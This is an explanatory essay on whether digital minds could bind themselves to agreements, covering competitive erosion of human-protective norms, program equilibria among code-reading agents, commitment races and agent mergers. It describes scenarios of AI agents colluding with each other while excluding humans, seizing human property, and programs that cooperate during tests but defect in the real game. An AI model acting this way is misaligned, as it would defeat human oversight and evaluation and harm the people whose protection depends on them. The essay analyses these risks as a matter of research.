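# How digital minds could bind themselves to agreements, and whether humans would be protected

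## Why digital minds would want binding agreements, and what humans have at stake

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. It may be an AI system or an emulated brain, which is a simulation that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain from a detailed scan. Whether such minds could be conscious is an open question, but the argument here doesn't depend on the answer. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, also sets consciousness aside and identifies digital minds by observable traits: steady goals, a stable personality, general intelligence, and the ability to learn and to act in some environment.

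Because a digital mind is software, anyone with access can copy it, edit it and inspect it. Editing makes agreements harder because a mind's goals may change after it makes a promise, but inspection makes them easier because another party might read the code and check what the mind will do. Nobody can check a human's intentions this way. Copying changes how populations grow. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) notes that a human baby takes nine months to produce, while a deleted mind can be replaced immediately with a finished copy of the newest edition. Growth is then limited by hardware, which can keep expanding for as long as its output pays for it. Something similar already happens on a small scale. OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026, according to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*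 (Lo and Zhao, 2026).

No one knows how many digital minds there will be. Shulman and Bostrom think they could vastly outnumber humans in a fairly short time. Shiller adds up their likely uses and gets a median estimate of about 5 million in 2030 and 874 million in 2045, roughly a tenth of today's human population. Humans would be in the minority only in the upper tail of the estimate, which exceeds 20 billion by 2035. But Shiller counts only minds that people will want to build, so any that bought hardware and copied themselves for their own reasons would add to the total. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters using a narrower definition that requires subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that such minds would exist by 2050. If the first arrived by 2040, the median respondent expected their combined capacity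 for welfare to match that of a billion humans within five years. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably leans towards people who already take the subject seriously.

### Competitive erosion

Suppose some digital minds keep a human-protective norm, meaning a rule that protects human lives, property or political standing but requires some sacrifice from the digital minds. For instance, they might leave farmland to humans even though a data centre there would earn more. Others drop the rule and use the resources they save to grow. Competitive erosion is the loss of a norm that requires sacrifice because those who drop it outgrow those who keep it.

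*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) is the classic statement of the worry, though it was not quite about human safety. Bostrom imagined emulated people who keep their hobbies, jokes and friendships competing with others who hand over as many of their mental functions as possible to specialised modules, or who work without pause. The second group wins even if it starts as a small minority. The same reasoning applies to any norm that puts its followers at a competitive disadvantage. Bostrom wanted to undermine the comfortable belief that evolution tends towards things we value, and was not predicting this outcome.

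A short calculation shows how little it takes. Let norm-keepers grow by 9% per period and norm-droppers by 10%, and let droppers start at 1% of the population. There is then one dropper for every 99 keepers, and each period multiplies that ratio by 1.10/1.09, or about 1.0092. The two groups are equal when

(1/99) × (1.10/1.09)^t = 1, which gives t = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.09) ≈ 503 periods.

After another 503 periods, the droppers make up 99%. Starting with fewer droppers helps little. If only one mind in a million drops the norm at first, the time until droppers make up half triples to about 1,513 periods. How much growth the keepers give up matters much more. If they grow at 9.9%, they keep their majority for about 5,050 periods.

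If a period is a year, the droppers take five hundred years to reach half the population. But Bostrom thought that a population of emulated minds might double in days or less. At 10% growth per period, doubling takes a little over seven periods, so droppers that double once a day would reach half in about ten weeks. Erosion can also happen sooner than this calculation suggests, because groups that foresee losing ground may give up the habits that put them at a disadvantage before anyone overtakes them.

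The number of keepers in this calculation continues to grow at 9%. Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which a group can be "outcompeted". It may lose its resources and die out, or it may survive indefinitely with a falling share of the world's wealth. While unclaimed land and energy remain, only the second has to happen. Once they run out, the keepers' resources fall along with their share, and the people they protect get less protection.

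*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful but costly trait disappearing in this way. Twenty AI agents answered arithmetic questions, all running on the same language model and differing only in their written instructions. Each began with 1,000 units of currency, earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit for every token (a small chunk of text) it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with one whose instructions were a varied copy of a successful agent's. At the start, the agents wrote about 309 tokens per question, enough to bankrupt an agent in its fifth round. After 25 rounds they wrote 160, and their accuracy had dropped from 37% to 10%, though nobody had asked for wrong answers and no agent knew the payment rule. In a second market, which fined mistakes and did not charge for tokens,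 accuracy rose to 94%.

So selection alone can remove a trait that disadvantages agents without bringing them any reward. But the trait in this experiment was doing sums carefully, which is not a norm that anyone held, and the experimenters arranged the conditions for selection by hand. Researchers still dispute how far such selection will act on AI systems outside a laboratory. The agents also had no memory and did not know they were competing, so they could not foresee the loss and agree to prevent it, whereas digital minds with foresight could try.

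### What the calculation leaves out

Keepers might punish droppers. A fine that takes more than one percentage point off the droppers' growth reverses the result. But policing takes resources, and *Interactive Alignment* (2026) identifies a difficulty specific to norms that benefit outsiders. Among humans, punishing cheats can spread even though it leaves the punisher worse off, because groups that do it cooperate better and beat groups that don't. A norm of helping humans gives a group of AI agents no such advantage, and the whole group gives something up even when every member complies.

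The growth lost by following a norm might also shrink. If the one-point gap in growth narrows by 1% each period, the droppers level off at about 2.5% of the population. This is quite plausible for some norms, such as feeding a fixed number of humans, which takes a smaller and smaller part of a growing economy. But the burden doesn't shrink for a norm that reserves a fixed percentage of everything for humans.

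Alternatively, the norm might benefit the AIs that follow it. Lo and Zhao model AI lineages whose members share weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and infrastructure, and so tend to fail together. If humans preferentially restore the systems that have helped them, then helping humans works as insurance, and natural selection can favour it despite what the AIs give up to help. This requires that humans accurately identify which systems have helped them and that the lineages continue to need humans. Selection tends to weaken both conditions. Lineages may learn to restore themselves, a growing AI population spreads human help thinner, and each human has a reason to leave checking AI behaviour to somebody else.

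Accounting for these omissions narrows the worry but doesn't remove it. Norms are at risk of eroding when they remain burdensome to follow, nobody enforces them, and those who follow them get nothing in return. A norm that protects humans could come to meet all three conditions as humans become less useful.

### Why a promise is not enough

Digital minds that saw erosion coming might all drop the norm even if they would all prefer to keep it. The prisoner's dilemma shows why. In it, two players each choose to cooperate (here, keep the norm) or defect (drop it) without knowing what the other will choose. Player A's payoff comes first in the table.

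| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting either way. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Suppose they talk beforehand and both promise to cooperate. The promises don't change the payoffs, so A still earns more by breaking its promise. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B doesn't. B can work this out, so it has no reason to believe A.

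A credible commitment would help. This is a promise that others have good reason to rely on, because breaking it is impossible, visible or subject to a penalty. A penalty is the simplest case. If each player forfeits a deposit of more than 2 by defecting, cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the other does. Visibility works if B can see A's defection in time to defect too, since A then chooses between 3 and 1. But if a player makes it impossible for itself to defect while the other stays free, the other does better by defecting, and the first player gets 0. Each side therefore wants a commitment that binds both at once, or one that binds it only if the other side is bound as well.

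Bostrom suggested that advanced minds might manage this better than humans do. Human alliances shift, but minds that could scan one another and control their own motives might commit themselves to an alliance permanently, and prove it. Four technologies might serve:

- Digital minds could read each other's source code before acting, and game theorists have studied when programs that do so can sustain cooperation (a program equilibrium).
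- They could make commitments that outsiders can verify, for example with a chip that signs a report of which software it is running.
- They could merge, replacing themselves with one agent that pursues a weighted combination of their goals.
- They could agree to set up a single authority above them all, which Bostrom calls a singleton.

A device that secures cooperation in each encounter may not secure it over generations. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a population in which some members are conditional cooperators. AI that makes cooperation credible leads them to cooperate where they would otherwise have defected, and this selects against the preferences that made the AI valuable. Cooperation may therefore not last unless something also keeps the population's preferences from changing.

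The table does not include humans. It describes a dilemma for digital minds only if they do better when all of them keep the norm than when all of them drop it. This could be true if they care about humans, or if each fears being the next weak party to lose protection. If they would instead all gain by dropping a norm that protects humans, they face no dilemma, and better tools for agreement would only help them divide what they take from humans.

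### What humans might want protected

The most basic thing humans have at stake is survival, which they could lose without anyone attacking them. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to need far less income than humans do. If digital minds multiply until their wages barely cover their running costs, humans could not live on the same wage. An equal basic income for everyone would not solve this, because rapid copying would push the payment down towards what a digital mind needs. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection can sustain some behaviour that benefits humans, but too little to keep them alive. They also find that AI lineages cannot drive the human population to zero while they need human help to recover from failures, because they weaken along with it.

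Humans who own part of the machine economy could live well on the returns, however low wages fell, as long as nobody took their property without consent or fair payment. Bostrom doubted that ownership would hold against much more powerful agents, who might seize property in a coup or through many small thefts, or get governments to change the law in their favour. But satisfying humans could take very few resources. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds that turn resources into well-being very efficiently, and giving 99.99% to those minds and 0.01% to humans. Judged by total welfare, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving the minds everything. By ordinary human standards, it may be more than 90% as good as humans keeping everything, because the economy would be so much larger. If a norm reduced the growth of those who kept it by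 0.01%, those who dropped it would need around half a million periods to go from a 1% share to half.

Humans might also want a say in decisions. If every mind gets one vote, whoever can afford to make the most copies wins elections and controls transfer payments and property rules. Shulman and Bostrom observe that human societies would change their constitutions if people could duplicate themselves, perhaps by making anyone who creates copies share a vote with them. The same rule could apply to digital minds without singling them out.

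A person can have some of these protections without the others. A ward of the state can survive without owning or deciding anything, and a foreigner can own property without having a vote. An agreement among digital minds could likewise keep humans alive and fed while excluding them from every decision. Whether humans are entitled to more than that is contested. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether privileges for humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy, but end by defending preserved human property and status as a reasonable compromise under moral uncertainty. They think describing a good compromise is easier than keeping it in force once digital minds outnumber and outpace the humans it benefits. One approach they raise is to create a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement and that design their successors to want it too. Competitive erosion directly threatens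 that plan, since a minority that stopped spending resources on the arrangement could outgrow the majority.

The evidence on whether digital minds could bind themselves to such an arrangement is indirect, because no society of independent digital minds has yet made a treaty, let alone kept one through hundreds of generations of competition. It comes from theory, engineering results, experiments with present AI systems, deployed software agents, and the history of agreements among human powers. Proofs hold only under their assumptions, engineers test components rather than whole systems, today's agents work inside institutions that humans run, and past states and empires could neither copy themselves nor read one another's minds.

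## Game theory of agents that can read each other's code

Game theorists have proved that cooperation can be stable where promises fail if agents can read the programs that decide one another's actions, a condition called source-code transparency. They study it with program games, in which each player of an ordinary game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs an action, and the players collect the payoffs for those two actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are the same as before: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the other player.

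A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player gains by being the only one to switch programs. Tennenholtz introduced the term in *Program equilibrium* (2004), though in the 1980s economists had already described games between programs that read each other's code. This transparency makes better equilibria possible, but two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, because neither player gains by cooperating with a program that will defect regardless.

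### Cooperating with exact copies

The simplest cooperating program is CliqueBot. It compares the other program's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise.

If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If A switches to any other program, B's CliqueBot detects the mismatch and defects, so A gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the two programs form an equilibrium. The players can cooperate this way even if they meet only once and have no outside enforcer.

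But CliqueBot is fragile. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that if someone from a different community writes a slightly different version, the two versions defect against each other. One extra space in the code is enough to cause this. Looser tests of the text make cheating easier. In the interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained the right words and defected anyway. Digital minds from different developers would almost never have identical code, so they would need a test of what a program does.

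### Cooperating on proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) presents a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise, so differences in the spacing or wording of the two programs' code need not prevent cooperation. No program can exploit FairBot, provided its proof system proves only true statements, because FairBot cooperates only when it has proved that the other program will too.

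The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. The first cooperates only if it can prove that the second will, which depends on whether the second can prove that the first will, and so on. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, resolves this apparent regress.

The theorem concerns what a proof system strong enough to do arithmetic can prove about its own proofs. For any statement P, if the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. So the system can prove this conditional only for statements that it can prove anyway, and it cannot prove its own reliability in general. This is surprising, because the conditional seems like something any reliable system should accept about every statement.

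Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, applies the theorem to FairBot roughly as follows:

1. Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. Suppose P had a proof. Each FairBot would then find a proof that the other cooperates, and would cooperate. So P would be true.
3. Step 2 uses nothing but the code of the two programs, so the proof system can go through the same reasoning. It can therefore prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".
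4. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
5. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

Proving P would make P true, so it matters which statement a program tries to prove. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") looks for a proof that the other program will defect, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. By the same argument, two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than FairBot.

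FairBot as described might search forever. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is a version that considers only proofs up to a fixed length k. In 2019 the mathematician Andrew Critch showed that Löb's theorem still holds under this limit and that two DupocBots cooperate once k is large enough. Critch assumed that the proof system could confirm its own proofs using few resources. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved a weaker version of that assumption for a specific system and showed that it is enough. Their proofs are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines.

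The Lean work settled some open questions, including what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot's owner gets 0. The work also found a limit of proof-based cooperation, which is that proving a search will find nothing can take a longer proof than the search allows. For example, a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot will cooperate with DupocBot, but only because it searches for a proof that DupocBot is CupodBot and finds none. DupocBot may be unable to prove within length k that this search fails, in which case it defects against a program that cooperates with it. Duclaux and colleagues examined all 78 pairings of twelve programs and settled 69. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem about the length of such proofs.

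Nobody yet has a practical figure for k. The proof shows that some threshold exists but doesn't compute it, and Levine lists finding one as an open problem. Cooper and colleagues raise the more basic problem that it may be impossible to prove anything about a large neural network's output. How well anyone can read real networks is an engineering question.

### Cooperating after a simulation

A program can also predict its opponent by running it. The obvious rule is to simulate the other program and copy whatever it does, but if both programs follow this rule, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixed this with a small element of chance:

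1. With a small probability e, cooperate without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, simulate the other program playing against this one, and copy its action.

When two such programs meet, A's program usually simulates B's, which usually simulates A's, and so on. Each layer has a chance e of cooperating without running another simulation, so the chain eventually ends. If e is 0.01, the chain averages 99 nested simulations. The innermost program cooperates, every layer above copies it, and both players get 3.

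Now suppose one player submits a program that always defects. The simulating program cooperates by chance with probability e, which gives the defector 5. The rest of the time it simulates the defector and copies the defection, which gives the defector 1. On average the defector earns

5e + 1(1 − e) = 1 + 4e.

This is less than 3 whenever e is below one half. At e = 0.01, the defector earns 1.04.

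A program that defects only occasionally is harder to deter, because its random choices in the simulation and the real game are separate, so it may cooperate in the first and defect in the second. If e is 0.4, a program that cooperates five times in six earns about 3.02, slightly more than the 3 earned by a program that always cooperates. With these payoffs, no program can earn more than 3 if e is at most one third. A small e is therefore safer, but it makes the chain of simulations longer.

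Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The program simulates its opponent instead of observing earlier rounds, so it can respond to a defection before it happens. It also works with opponents whose code is too complicated to prove things about.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that programs that use proof also cooperate with programs that use simulation. The simulating program either cooperates outright or copies its opponent, so DupocBot, which uses proof, can prove that if it cooperates, the simulator will too. By Löb's theorem, both cooperate. Designers who have never met could therefore choose different methods and their programs would still cooperate. This doesn't extend to CliqueBot, which defects against every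 program except itself.

Simulation is more difficult in larger groups. A program that simulates two others, each of which simulates two others in turn, sets off a growing tree of simulations that may never finish. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every program the same list of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. They also prove that without shared random numbers, programs that simulate each other cannot sustain some equilibria that programs comparing code can. A society of digital minds that relied on simulation might therefore need a source of random numbers that all its members trust.

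### Cooperation need not be fair

Both players get 3 in all these examples, but transparency doesn't require an equal split. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Programs can sustain any average payoffs that the players' strategies can produce, provided each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1, because a player can always defect, and the worst the other can do is defect too.

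Suppose B always cooperates while A cooperates only half the time. The outcome alternates between mutual cooperation and one-sided defection, so A averages (3 + 5)/2 = 4 and B averages (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. Each player submits a program that plays its part if the other's program is the expected one, and defects otherwise. If B switches to any other program, A's program defects and B gets at most 1, so B does better by accepting the unfair deal. A would lose even more by switching, so this too is an equilibrium.

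The split can be even more lopsided. If A cooperates one time in three, B averages 1 and A averages about 4.33. The theorem does not determine which of these outcomes occurs. That depends on which programs the players expect one another to submit, and a player with more influence over those expectations can get a higher payoff.

A player's minimum also depends on how much harm the others can do to it. In the prisoner's dilemma both players have the same minimum, but a party whose land and income others could seize at will might have a minimum close to zero. Anyone who isn't a player has no guaranteed minimum.

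Programs could use the same methods to enforce a norm that protects humans. Each would cooperate only with programs that keep the norm, so a digital mind that dropped it would lose the cooperation of all the others. This is an equilibrium as long as each mind gives up less by keeping the norm than it would by losing that cooperation. The threat of losing cooperation can then stop competition from eroding the norm. But cooperating without the norm can also be an equilibrium, and minds that get nothing from the norm would all prefer that.

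A party that cannot retaliate might be exploited even by programs that cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it could defect and get 5. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to defect in that case. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against a constant defector. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, but defects against the unconditional cooperator. Humans who depended on digital minds and had no way to withhold cooperation would be in the unconditional cooperator's position.

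### Seeing only part of the other program

So far each program has read all of the other's code. Duclaux and colleagues also studied what happens when a program learns only something about the other, and found a case in which this doesn't help. They say a player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit and any action it might prefer, it could submit another program that takes that action and looks exactly the same to its opponent. If both players have undetectable deviations, then the outcomes of program equilibria in which nobody randomises over programs are exactly the equilibria of the original game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect.

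B's program can reward or punish A only for what it observes. Suppose both are cooperating, and A swaps in a program that looks the same to B's program but defects. B's program still cooperates, so A gets 5 instead of 3. This can happen even when B knows a great deal about A, if none of it reveals what A will do. For instance, B might watch A's program respond to a thousand test cases. If A's program can distinguish the tests from the real game, it can cooperate in every test and then defect in the game.

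One unreadable player is enough to prevent cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The proof of the theorem implies that the unreadable player defects in any such equilibrium, and the other then does better by defecting too. Humans are unreadable in this sense because they have no source code. Digital minds could therefore use code-reading to cooperate with one another but not with humans. Humans would have to make their promises credible in another way, such as leaving a deposit or acting through software that the digital minds can inspect.

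Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of programs at levels of transparency from none to full. They used eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, a constant cooperator and a constant defector, and a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Programs that earned more than the average became more common, the same kind of selection that drives competitive erosion. Under full transparency, all 1,000 randomly drawn starting populations ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every one, with a final share between 15% and 100%. In 955 runs it coexisted with the constant cooperator and a program that copies how its opponent treats a constant cooperator. Selection doesn't remove constant cooperators, since they earn as much as DupocBot once everyone is cooperating. But they depend on other programs for protection, because defectors can invade a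 population made up only of constant cooperators.

The researchers then stopped showing each program its opponent's code and instead gave it the probability that the opponent was each of the eight programs. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that these probabilities removed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They also varied how cautious the programs were. At a caution level of 0.8, for example, a program cooperates only if it assigns at least 80% probability to its opponent being one it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity. Programs that behave alike were hard to tell apart in one version of the experiment, and programs with similar code were hard to tell apart in the other. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

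| Caution level | Similar behaviour is hard to tell apart | Similar code is hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency rises. In the first version, at a caution level of 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome when transparency is 0.47, but every simulated population reaches full cooperation at 0.48. Below the thresholds, populations settle into mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they keep cycling. Programs that require certainty before they cooperate need complete transparency, which real digital minds may never have.

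The sharp thresholds depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem concerning proof length. If that assumption is false, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but more cautious programs can also cooperate at some low levels of transparency and then stop cooperating at higher ones. The exact figures are also specific to these eight programs. More generally, partial transparency can be enough for cooperation if the programs accept some risk.

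### Threats and races to commit

A readable program can make a threat as credible as an offer to cooperate. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of a 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues, illustrates the danger with a game called Costly War. Two nations can divide a territory worth 100 however they like, but if they fail to agree, they fight and each loses 50.

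Suppose one nation commits first, and visibly, to fight unless it gets 90. The other can accept 10 or lose 50, so it accepts 10. Each nation therefore wants to commit first, which creates a commitment race. If both commit before either sees what the other has done, they go to war, though both would have preferred almost any agreement.

This can happen even if both nations reason carefully. Say each chooses between two programs. The hard program demands 90 and fights if it doesn't get it. The flexible program proposes an even split but accepts 10 from a hard opponent. Let p be the probability, in one nation's view, that the other has chosen the flexible program. Its expected payoffs are then

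hard: 90p − 50(1 − p)

flexible: 50p + 10(1 − p).

The hard program is better whenever p is above 0.6. If each nation thinks the other is 70% likely to be flexible, both choose the hard program and both lose 50. Reading each other's code doesn't help, because by then both have committed to their programs.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) models this problem more generally. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, want the same resource. At a moment T, each learns which single program the other has committed to. The programs then bargain, announcing their demands and what each will do if the talks fail, such as walking away or fighting. If the demands are compatible, the agents split the resource. If they are incompatible, as when Alice has locked in a demand for 50% and Bob one for 70%, both do what they said they would if the talks failed.

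Before T, each agent can do three things at any moment. It can make a commitment, such as never taking less than half. It can open or close the channels through which it learns about the other agent's commitments. Or it can prepare, by thinking longer or developing better ways to commit. Committing early may put pressure on the other agent, while waiting lets an agent make a better-informed commitment. An agent could also commit first to a general principle, such as treating both sides impartially, and work out the details later.

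An agent can defend itself by making sure it cannot see another agent's commitments. If Alice is still working on a sophisticated program, Bob might rush to commit to a high demand, hoping that she will see it and adapt. He has less reason to try this if she cannot see it. But Bob can defend himself in the same way, and then neither knows what the other has committed to.

The programs in this model can be conditional, so an agent doesn't have to choose between making an inflexible demand and giving in to whoever commits first. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually give way. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree, so an even split is still possible with an opponent that won't give way.

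Program equilibrium assumes that each player's choice is the best response to what the other actually chose. DiGiovanni drops this assumption because agents that commit before they know each other's choices may guess wrong. This change is realistic, and it means that agents may not reach a peaceful equilibrium even if one exists. The model is still simplified, since it has only two agents, so reputation plays no part, and every commitment is fully credible. It is a framework for thinking about bargaining and does not estimate how often bargaining would fail.

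### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a way to limit the damage from clashing demands. In a safe Pareto improvement, the parties agree to change how they play so that nobody ends up worse off than they would have been, however the bargaining would have gone. Suppose two parties are about to fight over a territory, and both know that the first has a 60% chance of winning. Even if they disagree about who deserves the territory, they could hold a lottery that gives it to the first party with 60% probability. Each keeps the same chance of getting the territory, and both avoid the damage of a war.

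Their proposal left two problems. There are usually many possible improvements, and the parties may fail to agree on one. It was also unclear whether each party would have its own reasons to take part. DiGiovanni and colleagues addressed both problems with what they call renegotiation programs. Each program first works out what would happen by default. If the default is bad for both parties, the program names a set of outcomes it would accept instead, and the two programs move to an outcome in both sets. Under certain assumptions, each party does at least as well by adding particular outcomes to its program's set, whatever it expects the other to do. If both add them, each is guaranteed at least what it would get from the efficient agreement it likes least.

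In Costly War, the worst efficient agreement for either nation is to get 0 while the other takes the whole territory. The guarantee therefore spares each nation a loss of 50, but ensures only that it gets at least 0. Both could still get exactly 0, for instance by leaving the territory empty.

Softening the penalty works only if the parties bargain as they would if the penalty were still war. In the earlier calculation, the hard program was the better choice when p was above 0.6. If a clash does no harm, the hard program's expected payoff rises to 90p, and it becomes the better choice whenever p is above 0.2. A nation that expects this might refuse to soften the penalty, because fear of war was restraining its opponent. Renegotiation programs deal with this by making the softer penalty conditional on a commitment to bargain as before, which each side can check by reading the other's code.

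The guarantee also requires every commitment to be fully credible and the parties to commit at the same time, each without knowing what the other has chosen. DiGiovanni's later model allows agents to commit one after another, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to a commitment race. The guarantee protects only the parties to the bargain. If two digital minds are about to fight over land where humans live, a lottery would spare those humans the war but still give their land to one of the digital minds.

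## The theory of merging several agents into one

Two digital minds that can read each other's code still have separate goals, so they have to bargain again whenever there is something new to divide. They could avoid this by merging, which means building a joint successor to pursue a weighted combination of their goals and giving it everything they own. The computer engineer Wei Dai posted an early version of this proposal, *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), to an internet mailing list.

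### Why merging might beat trading

Dai started with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain over terms and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on agency costs, which are the losses that arise when managers and staff pursue their own ends.

AIs face the same choice, but Dai thought merging would suit them better. They can design their successor to want exactly what they agreed on, so it has no private ends to pursue and creates no ongoing agency costs. Trading would still incur costs with every deal.

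Each party has to verify only that the new AI will pursue the agreed combination of goals, and only once, while it is being built. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. An existing AI might display one program and run another, whereas both parties can watch the new one being built from the first line of code. This is a conjecture about engineering that Dai did not demonstrate.

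If the theory is right, a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one. Dai also considered minds that cannot merge this way but can modify themselves. Each could adopt the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that all of them had done so. This process might stall when only two blocs remain, because no third party is left to check. Two blocs would not need a third party if they could build a successor together while both watched.

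### Harsanyi's theorem

"A weighted combination of goals" has a precise meaning if each party has a utility function. This assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent prefers whichever option has the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about combining such functions. Harsanyi was writing about individuals and society, but the theorem applies equally to the parties to a merger and their successor. In the version that Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out, it has three assumptions:

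1. Each party ranks lotteries over outcomes consistently enough for a utility function to represent its ranking. For instance, a party that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
2. The successor does the same.
3. If every party likes one lottery at least as much as another, so does the successor. If some party also strictly prefers it, the successor strictly prefers it too.

It follows that the successor's utility function is a weighted sum of the parties' functions. With two parties,

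U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + c,

where the weights w₁ and w₂ are positive and the constant c makes no difference to any choice.

By the third assumption, if every party is indifferent between two lotteries, the successor is too, so its rating of a lottery can depend only on the parties' ratings. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each party rates the toss at the average of its ratings of the two, and so does the successor. The successor's rating must therefore be a weighted sum of the parties' ratings plus a constant, because no other function of their ratings averages in this way.

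Mongin (1994) states the theorem with a weaker third assumption, which requires only that the successor be indifferent whenever all the parties are. The result is still a weighted sum, but the weights can be zero or negative. In either version, anyone who isn't a party has no weight and counts only as far as some party cares about them.

Harsanyi saw the theorem as a defence of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Most of the debate that Greaves reviews is about whether these utility functions measure well-being, which hardly matters to parties that only want what they prefer. Some critics also reject the third assumption because they value equality for its own sake. But parties to a merger have a practical reason to accept this assumption, since a successor that violated it would sometimes pass over an option that all of them liked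 better.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gives an example that shows what the weights do. Alice and Bob own a robot that is about to divide a cake. To each of them, no cake is worth 0, half is worth 20 and the whole cake is worth 30. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, the robot's options score

all to Alice: 30r

half each: 20

all to Bob: 30(1 − r).

The robot splits the cake if r is between one third and two thirds. Outside that range it gives the whole cake to whoever has the larger weight.

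### When the parties make different forecasts

In Harsanyi's lotteries, everyone accepts the same probabilities. Critch asked what happens when the parties disagree about the facts. Suppose Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. They could tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Based on their own beliefs, each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is better than the 20 they would get from a split.

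A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out this plan. Critch proved that at least one of the two expects less than 27, whatever the weights.

The general result concerns plans that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other plan would be better for one party without being worse for another. To follow such a plan, a joint successor has to use each party's own beliefs when it judges what is good for that party. It also has to multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that the party's beliefs gave to what the successor then observed. If the parties start with weights w₁ and w₂ and gave the observation probabilities p₁ and p₂, the first party's new weight is

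w₁p₁ / (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂).

In the cake example, a red tint raises Alice's weight from 0.5 to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. This is above two thirds, so she gets the whole cake.

In a less extreme case, A and B start with equal weights, and A gives some event a probability of 80% while B gives it 30%. If the event happens, A's weight becomes 0.40/(0.40 + 0.15), or about 73%, and B's falls to 27%. If it doesn't, A has 22% and B has 78%. Before the event, A expects to end up with an average weight of 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 22%, or about 63%. B, using its own probabilities, also expects about 63% for itself. They cannot both be right, but both would sign because each thinks the shifting weights are a bet in its favour.

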